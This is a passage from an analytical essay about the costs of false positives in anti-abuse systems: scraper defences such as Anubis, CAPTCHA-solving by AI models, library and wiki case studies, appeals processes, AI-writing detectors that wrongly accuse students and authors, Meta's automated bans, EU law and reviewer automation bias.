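Seventeen days of computing on a free machine is negligible for a company with a data centre, but few people would wait 21 minutes to read a page.

Ormandy's argument is only a little weaker if, as defenders of Anubis can reply, many scrapers don't keep their tokens and would have to solve a new puzzle for every page. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the library catalogue at the University of North Carolina (UNC) received 648,861 requests on one day in December 2024. Ormandy's machine would take less than six hours to solve a four-zero puzzle for each of them.

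A better reply is that most scrapers never attempt the puzzle. Iaso says that the most common ones can't run JavaScript, the code that web pages send to browsers, and that many others lack the modern features Anubis needs. A scraper can get past by imitating a full browser, but Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* notes that this takes extra computing. If so, the need to run a browser matters more than the puzzle's hashing.

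Operators' reports suggest that Anubis worked well at first. Duke University Libraries' catalogue normally gets about one request a second from people, and it had stopped working when bots pushed the rate above 40. After the libraries began introducing Anubis in June 2025, their sites responded much faster. But in August the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that crawlers had learned to solve the Anubis challenges and were slowing it down, according to Pro, in *Codeberg*. Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN, gave this kind of adaptation as one reason he hadn't been tempted to install such a system.

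Some scrapers may not have adapted as the ones at Codeberg had. In *More attacks by dump AI-bots* (November 2025), Brucker still found that Anubis reduced the load on servers a lot, though he expected crawlers to solve the puzzles once enough websites used them. A small site may therefore benefit for longer from an uncommon defence that nobody has bothered to beat.

### Old devices and text-only browsers

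Iaso acknowledges that Anubis locks out people with text-only browsers or machines too old to update, and calls this "a tradeoff that I am not happy about". Ormandy was trying to read Linux development pages without a desktop browser, and he describes the tool's forums as full of complaints from people with limited devices. Duke warns that people are at higher risk of a wrongful block if they are off its network, use older browsers or have cookies turned off. Archiveteam's *Anubis* says that some of the crawlers the group's volunteers use to preserve web pages fail the Anubis check, which leaves some sites out of its archives.

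OSNews reports that the version of Anubis that works without JavaScript uses "meta refresh", a web instruction that tells the browser to load a page again. This helps people who turn JavaScript off for security, but those who also block cookies or automatic reloading can still fail the check. The code host SourceHut tested Anubis and chose a rival tool that doesn't use JavaScript challenges, according to *Re* (Andy, 2025), a message to a Debian mailing list.

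The newer check involves no long calculation. If it stops scrapers about as well as the hashing does, operators could drop the hashing and spare people with slow devices the wait.

### Picture puzzles

Software has become much better at solving puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out images or sliding pieces into place. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, GPT-5.4 70% and the weakest model 9%. The models did worse when the page was cluttered or when the test also checked how they had reached the answer. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones, so current success rates are probably higher.

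Specialised training can also make up for a weaker model. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that such training raised an open model's success rate on another set of puzzles from 39% to 84%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.4.

People also get some puzzles wrong. In a trial reported in *VIPER Strike* (2026), ten volunteers each attempted 100 puzzles from each of four providers. They got between 88% and 95% right, depending on the provider, and took about seven seconds per puzzle on average. The volunteers were university students and staff aged 20 to 35, so the general public would probably do worse.

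These studies suggest that a failed puzzle is weak evidence of a bot, although their percentages come from different puzzles and so don't show whether the best models now beat people. In the small trial described earlier, people with impaired vision who weren't wearing glasses failed 52% of their reCAPTCHA attempts. If they did equally badly on a puzzle that an AI model failed only 10% of the time, they would fail it about five times as often as bots using that model.

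Allowing more attempts helps both bots and people. A model that solves 70% of puzzles would pass at least one of three about 97% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Allowing only one attempt would stop 30% of these bots, but also around one in ten of the young volunteers. Harder puzzles may do no better, which helps explain why Google and others are turning to checks on the device.

### Careless abusers and determined ones

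An easily beaten defence can still be useful, because many abusers never try to beat it. *Fix Wikimedia captchas*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker Wikipedia's developers use, describes a picture test that ordinary text-recognition software could solve about a third of the time. The page, mostly from around 2020, estimates that the test kept out 66% to 99% of spambots and that people failed it 20% to 30% of the time. When developers turned it off as an experiment, a large amount of spam arrived immediately.

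But between 2,000 and 10,000 spambots a month still got through, and volunteers had to find and block them. The test stopped careless spammers, who run the same simple program against thousands of sites, but did little against anyone who made a modest effort. It also shut out people who couldn't see the image or read Latin letters. One proposed replacement was easier for people to read, yet the same software solved it less than 1% of the time. It would have shut out fewer people and let in fewer spambots, at least until spammers improved their software.

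Similarly, text detectors catch a student who pastes in a chatbot's first answer more easily than one who asks it to imitate a particular author.

Operators can easily credit a strict filter with stopping abusers whom a mild one would also have stopped. Suppose 900 of 1,000 abusers are careless and the other 100 are determined. A mild filter stops all the careless ones and wrongly flags 0.2% of 99,000 innocent users, or 198 people. A strict filter wrongly flags 1%, or 990 people, and also stops 60 of the determined abusers until they adapt. After that, the strict filter still looks 90% effective because it stops 900 of the 1,000 abusers, but it stops no more abusers than the mild filter would and flags 792 more innocent people.

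Some strict rules affect only those who choose to follow them. A site's robots.txt file lists which pages bots may visit, but nothing forces them to comply. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots were less likely to obey more restrictive instructions, and that many rarely or never checked the file. A total ban may therefore keep out a research crawler that follows the file while a scraper that ignores it continues.

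How abusers respond to a stricter defence depends on their motives as well as their skill. *Characterizing Online Vandalism* (2020), a study of why people vandalise Wikipedia, suggests that making vandalism take longer may deter casual vandals, but that others may enjoy the obstacle. Someone who scrapes data for profit is more likely to weigh its value against the cost of getting it.

### A library's year of escalation

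The most detailed before-and-after evidence on scraping comes from UNC's libraries. In spring 2024 their crawlers came mainly from cloud companies' addresses, and temporary bans on known AI crawlers helped. A second wave began that autumn from ordinary households' internet providers, probably through a network of proxies. Casden and colleagues describe what happened as the libraries tried one defence after another:

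| Defence | What happened | Innocent people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of 80, then 60, requests in five minutes | Brief relief, then slower bots | People behind shared addresses |
| Limit on search filters | Worked for nearly a month | Readers making very detailed searches |
| Blocks on groups of 256 addresses | Traffic moved to East Asia | Neighbours of a flagged address |
| Bans on China, then Brazil | Traffic moved almost at once | Everyone there |
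| Commercial firewall | Worked for nearly a month | People it rated untrustworthy |
| Cloudflare's Turnstile on complex searches | Load fell within hours | People whose browsers fail the check |

The limit on search filters was unusually well targeted, because readers seldom combine many filters, such as subject and language, in a catalogue search, whereas the crawlers used huge numbers of odd combinations. Searches for "Finnish" and "Music" rose from 15 in all of November to 11,329 on December 4. The libraries consulted their user-experience staff, set the limit at between eight and 12 filters, and exempted people on campus or using the university's VPN.

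Requests fell 81%, from 3,604,924 in the week before the limit to 673,031 in the week after. The libraries received only one complaint about the limit in five months. Some people surely left without complaining, but few readers need so many filters. The crawlers then adapted, and the libraries lowered the limit and banned visitors after a single flagged search.

When the libraries later removed the filter limit, the outages returned, and they ended when staff restored it. This is stronger evidence than a fall in requests, which could have happened by chance since crawlers come and go. It suggests that the limit helped even after some crawlers had learned to avoid it. The country bans did far more harm for the protection they gave, because they shut out every reader in China or Brazil and the crawlers moved elsewhere.

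Turnstile had caused only two reported problems in its first four months, partly because the libraries used it sparingly. They checked each visitor at most once a day, did not check simple searches or views of individual records, and again exempted people on campus. Readers off campus were still at risk, particularly those with unusual browsers that Turnstile sometimes rejects.

### When wikis began requiring accounts

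UNC counted requests but couldn't say how many innocent readers it had lost. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) measured both abuse and harm to innocent users on 136 wikis, websites that their readers can edit, hosted by Wikia. These wikis had suddenly stopped accepting edits from people without accounts. Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after, allowing for each wiki's own trend.

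| Per week, on a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The rule worked very well against bad edits, but the typical wiki lost about six lasting edits for every bad one it prevented. That is worthwhile only if a bad edit does more harm than the loss of six good ones. The true ratio may be closer to five, because some of the lost edits would only have undone vandalism that the rule prevented. Even people who already had accounts contributed less, perhaps because they had fewer newcomers' edits to improve.

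Results varied, and the number of lasting edits rose on 50 of the wikis. Administrators may have asked for the change during a burst of vandalism that would have faded anyway. The study predates generative AI, and eight weeks may be too short for vandals to adapt. An AI agent can now fill in a registration form, so the same rule might stop fewer determined abusers today while still deterring a casual visitor who wants to correct a spelling mistake.

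Research on Wikipedia suggests that the effect of restricting edits also depends on the quality of the article being protected. *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) studied articles for which editors had asked administrators to restrict editing. High-quality articles tended to get worse without protection, while low-quality ones improved. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) examined 17 language editions of Wikipedia that held some edits for review before publishing them, and found little evidence that this changed the quality of contributions.

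### What a good test would measure

A randomised trial would avoid many of these doubts. Wikimedia Phabricator's *hCaptcha* describes one on French Wikipedia, in which 90% of visitors to the sign-up page get a newer commercial test and 10% get the old one. Wikimedia Phabricator also describes a related trial on editing, in which the new test is expected to show a visible challenge in only about 0.1% of sessions. The planned measures include the share of people who go on to publish their edit. Completion rates like this can reveal people who give up without complaining.

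A trial also needs to count abuse independently of the filter, for example by the number of accounts that moderators later ban. Otherwise, every abuser who gets past the filter is counted as innocent. The trial should report results by device, language and type of connection, because a small average loss can hide a complete block on one group. Wikimedia has decided not to support software without JavaScript in the new test, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, so a trial that counts only visitors whose browsers load the test would leave out people who use such software.

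Bots can also distort the comparison if those that fail the new test can return and get the old one. Abuse then shifts to the group taking the old test, which makes the new test look better than it would if everyone had to take it. The trial must run long enough for abusers to respond. A three-week trial of UNC's filter limit would have ended before the crawlers began avoiding it.

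## Whether appeals and human review repair the harm

Operators often defend a strict filter by saying they can reverse its mistakes. A wrongful ban that lasts an hour does much less harm than a permanent one, so a good appeals process would justify accepting more false positives. How many more depends on how many innocent people appeal and whether reviewers recognise that they are innocent in time.

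### How much appeals can undo

Suppose a platform wrongly bans 50,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and reviewers reverse 80% of those bans, only 4,000 people (8%) get their accounts back, and the other 46,000 stay banned.

In this example, getting more innocent people to appeal would help more than better reviewing. If reviewers recognised every innocent person who appealed, they would restore another 1,000 accounts. If twice as many innocent people appealed, reviewers with the same 80% success rate would restore another 4,000.

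Appeals this weak hardly change the best threshold for an operator who weighs the harm of both errors. In the earlier example, where a false positive was ten times as harmful as a missed abuser, appeals that undo 8% of the harm would reduce that ratio to 9.2 and lower the threshold only from 91% to 90%. Even this small change assumes that getting an account back makes up for the time without it.

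A platform can't calculate the share of wrongly banned users who win their appeals, because it doesn't know which bans were wrong. It can only publish the share of all appeals that succeed, including appeals from abusers. Suppose a platform has correctly banned 950,000 abusers and wrongly banned 50,000 of its 100 million innocent users. If 5,000 of the wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of them win, while 2% of the abusers appeal and 1% of those fool the reviewers, the platform receives 24,000 appeals and grants 4,190. Its published reversal rate is 17%, although 5% of its bans were wrong and it banned 0.05% of its innocent users.

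If instead 20% of the abusers appeal, the reversal rate falls to 3%, even though the same 4,000 innocent people get their accounts back. As with the AI companies' bans, a low reversal rate doesn't by itself show that the filter is accurate.

### Students who had to prove their innocence

Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described by Bergin (2025) in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*. The university calls those figures "substantially overstated" and says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including every case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Investigators can err in either direction, so the share of accused students who were innocent may be higher or lower than a quarter.

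One nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months for her university to clear her. Her transcript said "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she missed out on a position. The university could correct the transcript afterwards, but the recruitment round had passed.

Students told Bergin that they had to prove they hadn't cheated. Staff asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. A paramedic student handed over dozens of pages of evidence to answer one report that highlighted 84% of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent back the same essay without the highlighting. Emails and documents seen by Australia's ABC suggest that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone, which appears to contradict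 its claim that it dismissed such cases immediately.

A New York court overturned a finding against another student in January 2026. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, had submitted an essay after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Judge Marber (2026) recounts in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that Newby's professor reported him after Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and sent results from two other detectors, which had put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer still found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

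The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, and advised him to object. Newby appealed to the same officer, who turned him down two days later.

Marber annulled the finding because the professor's email undermined the accusation and the officer had ignored the contrary detector results. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice and let one person both decide the case and hear the appeal. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used AI, but Marber ruled that the university had treated him arbitrarily and did not decide who wrote the essay.

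Newby's record was wrong for 14 months, and he needed a lawyer to get it corrected. He also asked the court for his tuition and costs, but the court denied every request it didn't specifically address. The judge was right that a reviewer should look at all the evidence. But a clean result from another detector is fairly weak evidence, because a student who cheated can try detectors until one labels the essay human-written.

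In England and Wales, students who have completed their university's complaints or appeals procedure can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Like the New York court, it mainly examines whether the university acted fairly and can't replace the university's academic judgement with its own. Such bodies can correct an unfair process, but an innocent student who had a fair hearing and lost will find it much harder to get help.

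### Answering a score

A plagiarism checker shows the earlier text it matched, so an accused student can compare the two and perhaps point out that the overlap is a quotation. An AI detector returns only a label and a probability. Chambers and Kelley note that it can't cite evidence in the same way, so nobody can cross-check the result.

After a reader accused him of using AI, the writer Freddie deBoer found that Pangram's result for the same text could change with how much of it he submitted. In deBoer (2026), *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, he reports that Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words 100% AI-written with high confidence, but labelled the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, 100% human-written with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram classed those as human too.

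The only evidence that deBoer wrote the essay without AI is his own statement, but the results contradict each other whoever wrote it. Pangram's chief executive told NPR that the detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts. That may explain the first result, but not the high confidence. A reviewer could at least check whether the detector still flags the text when it is run on the whole document.

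Accused writers usually have to show how they worked, because a detector's score is so hard to refute. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* describes Taylor Hahn, a Johns Hopkins University lecturer who questioned a student after Turnitin flagged more than 90% of a paper as AI-generated. The student immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings, and Hahn concluded that the detector was wrong.

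Writers have to start collecting evidence of how they wrote a work before anyone accuses them of using AI. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) advises authors to write in software that records a document's history, keep every note, disclose any AI use and back everything up. Most of this costs little money, but writers give up some privacy when a stranger reads their abandoned drafts and searches. Someone who composes in their head or deletes old versions may have nothing to show.

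Drafts also don't prove authorship. A cheat can ask a chatbot for an outline and several rough versions, or type out the chatbot's answer slowly enough to create a convincing edit history. As this becomes more common, reviewers will have reason to trust drafts less, and honest writers may have to record more of their work to be believed.

### Authors and their agents

Publishing has no equivalent of a university appeal. In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a first-time novelist, lost a two-book deal worth more than $2 million after his agents withdrew the manuscript. They said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion" and that parts of his account had changed, but they did not say that AI had written it.

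Falade says he used AI for research but not for writing, and believes his race contributed to the scrutiny. He has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), but there was no tribunal to examine them. Plagiarism Today points out that agents would be unlikely to give up a large commission without serious doubts. The public evidence doesn't show who is right.

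In November 2026, a British publisher ran Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's novel through the detector Pangram, which indicated AI-generated text. Her agent dropped her within hours and began cancelling existing deals, according to the agent's letter, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack. O'Connor Mertens had already given the agent eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, and two other detectors had already cleared parts of the novel. She denies that AI wrote the book, The Bookseller reports in *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. She admitted using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, which might matter because Pangram can flag human writing that AI has lightly edited.

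Even when AI did contribute to a text, it can be unclear who was responsible. Pangram scored Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* as 78% AI. Ballard denied using AI and said that someone she had hired to edit the book might have introduced it. Hachette cancelled the American edition and pulped British copies, according to Fortune (2026).

Some accused writers probably are guilty. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, cites a test of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, but flagged a growing share of later articles. This suggests that AI use explains most of the recent flags, and that the detector isn't simply reacting to an African style of English. (With no errors in 150 articles, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%.)

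How much an author's drafts should count depends on how reliable the detector is. Pangram's makers claim that it wrongly flags one text in 24,000, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). Suppose that 1% of manuscripts are AI-written, that the detector catches 90% of them, and that honest authors are three times as likely to have convincing drafts as authors who used AI. If the company's claim holds for novels, a flagged novelist with convincing drafts is still almost 99% likely to have used AI. If the real rate for novels is one in 200, the probability is only about 38%. An agent who treats the flag as decisive is relying on an error rate that neither the agent nor the author can easily check for novels.

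Appeals can't help writers who change their prose to avoid a flag, as the ghostwriter Sally McGraw does, because there is no decision to appeal. Alex Kirshner, whose *Slate* article The Week quotes, runs his work through the AI detector Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check.

### Meta's wrongful bans

More than 500 people told the BBC in 2025 that Meta had wrongly closed their Facebook or Instagram accounts, many of them over alleged breaches of its rules on child sexual exploitation. They described losing family photos and businesses, and some feared a visit from the police. Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem, according to TechRound.

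Meta promises to review the account of anyone who appeals a suspension, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. A successful appeal restores the account, and a failed one makes the ban permanent. Some people made more progress by contacting a journalist than by appealing. Yassmine Boussihmed, a 26-year-old in the Netherlands, lost the Instagram account for her dress shop in April 2025. Meta restored her accounts after the BBC asked its press office about them, but suspended her personal one again five minutes later.

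Another man spent a month appealing. Slashdot, relaying the BBC's report, says a human moderator apparently rechecked his case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked about his case, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook too. Two days later he regained access to Facebook but not Instagram.

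Journalists hear from people whose appeals failed, so we can't estimate from these cases how often appeals succeed. The cases do show that Meta's reviewers can uphold a ban that the company later calls a mistake, and that a restored account isn't necessarily safe.

In March 2026 Meta announced plans to let AI decide more bans, and it later laid off some of the people who did this work, according to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026). Also in March, Camille Hanson, who teaches English with her husband to almost a million followers, received a notice accusing her of fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review.

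In September, Jasmine Ault in Toronto learned within minutes of appealing that Meta had closed her case and wouldn't let her appeal again. Meta's explanation was that her 20-year-old Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Innocent users can't rebut an accusation like this because it doesn't say what they supposedly did.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, raised "due process concerns" about account bans in June, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). That autumn, Meta blamed system errors for restrictions on the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the American protest movement No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace,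 2026). Unlike well-known groups, most people with a personal account can't attract press coverage when this happens.

### Rights in European law

People in the European Union have stronger rights than Ault did in Canada. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits automated decisions about people.

| Rule | What a user can get | Main limit |
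|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Specific reasons for a restriction, including whether automation was involved | Excludes deceptive bulk advertising |
| DSA, Article 20 | A free internal complaint for at least six months, which software alone can't decide | Small companies are exempt |
| DSA, Article 21 | Review by a certified outside body, free or for a nominal fee | The body can't bind the platform |
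| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Has exceptions for contracts, consent and national law |

The limit on Article 17 is a problem for innocent people whom a filter mistakes for spammers. A platform that believes an account is sending deceptive bulk advertising may think it doesn't have to give the owner reasons. Without them, the owner will struggle to show that the platform is wrong.

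Article 21 might have helped Hanson, who lives in Portugal. Meta told her it would not review her case again, but she could in principle have gone to an outside body. According to the European Commission, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in just over half of the cases they closed.

People with a strong case are more likely to persist through two rounds of complaint, so these figures don't mean that half of the platforms' decisions are wrong. The figures cover removed posts as well as closed accounts, and platforms can refuse to follow the rulings. Eighteen hundred disputes is very few for services with hundreds of millions of European users, so most people don't know about these bodies or don't use them.

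Article 22 of the GDPR covers more than platforms, but it protects people only from decisions that software makes alone. The EU's highest court broadened that protection in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A student might argue the same about a detector score that a university always follows. A platform that relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

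Many of the blocks described earlier offer no real appeal. The DSA's complaint rights mainly protect people who already have an account or have posted something. Someone whose IP address is blocked by a website, or whose email domain is rejected by a sign-up form, usually hasn't done either. The contact form may be on the site that won't load. Being refused one web page is also unlikely to count as a serious effect under the GDPR, even if dozens of sites refuse the same person.

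### Reviewers who see the score

A right to human review does little good if the reviewer simply follows the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in medicine by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced also fell, from 82% to about 45%.

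People who review accusations of AI writing might be even easier to mislead than the radiologists, since an essay often contains nothing that settles who wrote it. But unlike the radiologists, they can question the accused person and look at drafts. Hahn overruled Turnitin's result after doing so, and hearing panels at Washington State University rejected cases whose only evidence was a detector result.

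A rule against relying on scores alone doesn't guarantee that reviewers will judge the work independently of the score. The University of Melbourne tells staff to consider other evidence before they report misconduct, but students, tutors and student advocates told the student magazine Farrago that the distinction between a flag and evidence is often blurred. An instructor who has seen a high score may take ordinary features, such as a tidy structure, as confirmation.

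Some reviewers accuse writers without seeing a detector score. A scientist writing in Dementia Researcher describes how one reviewer called their paper "obviously ChatGPT" without offering evidence. The editor vaguely agreed, finding the style unusual. The scientist had not used ChatGPT to write any of it.

An appeal helps only if the second reviewer can spot the first one's mistakes. Meta argues that people aren't better reviewers than AI, and its spokesperson told the *New York Times* that its new AI tools make 13% fewer errors than human staff and find 10% more violations. Even if that is true, tools that are good at the first review aren't necessarily good at judging appeals. If 1,000 innocent people appeal, a second AI system that repeats 90% of the first system's errors would clear 100 of them, while a person who judges each case independently and gets a fifth wrong would clear 800.

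An operator can test whether its reviewers judge cases independently or defer to the machine's score. It could take cases where it already knows the right verdict, attach a wrong score to some of them, and compare the verdicts with those of reviewers who saw no score. If the wrong scores sway reviewers, the operator should have them record their own judgement before they see the machine's.
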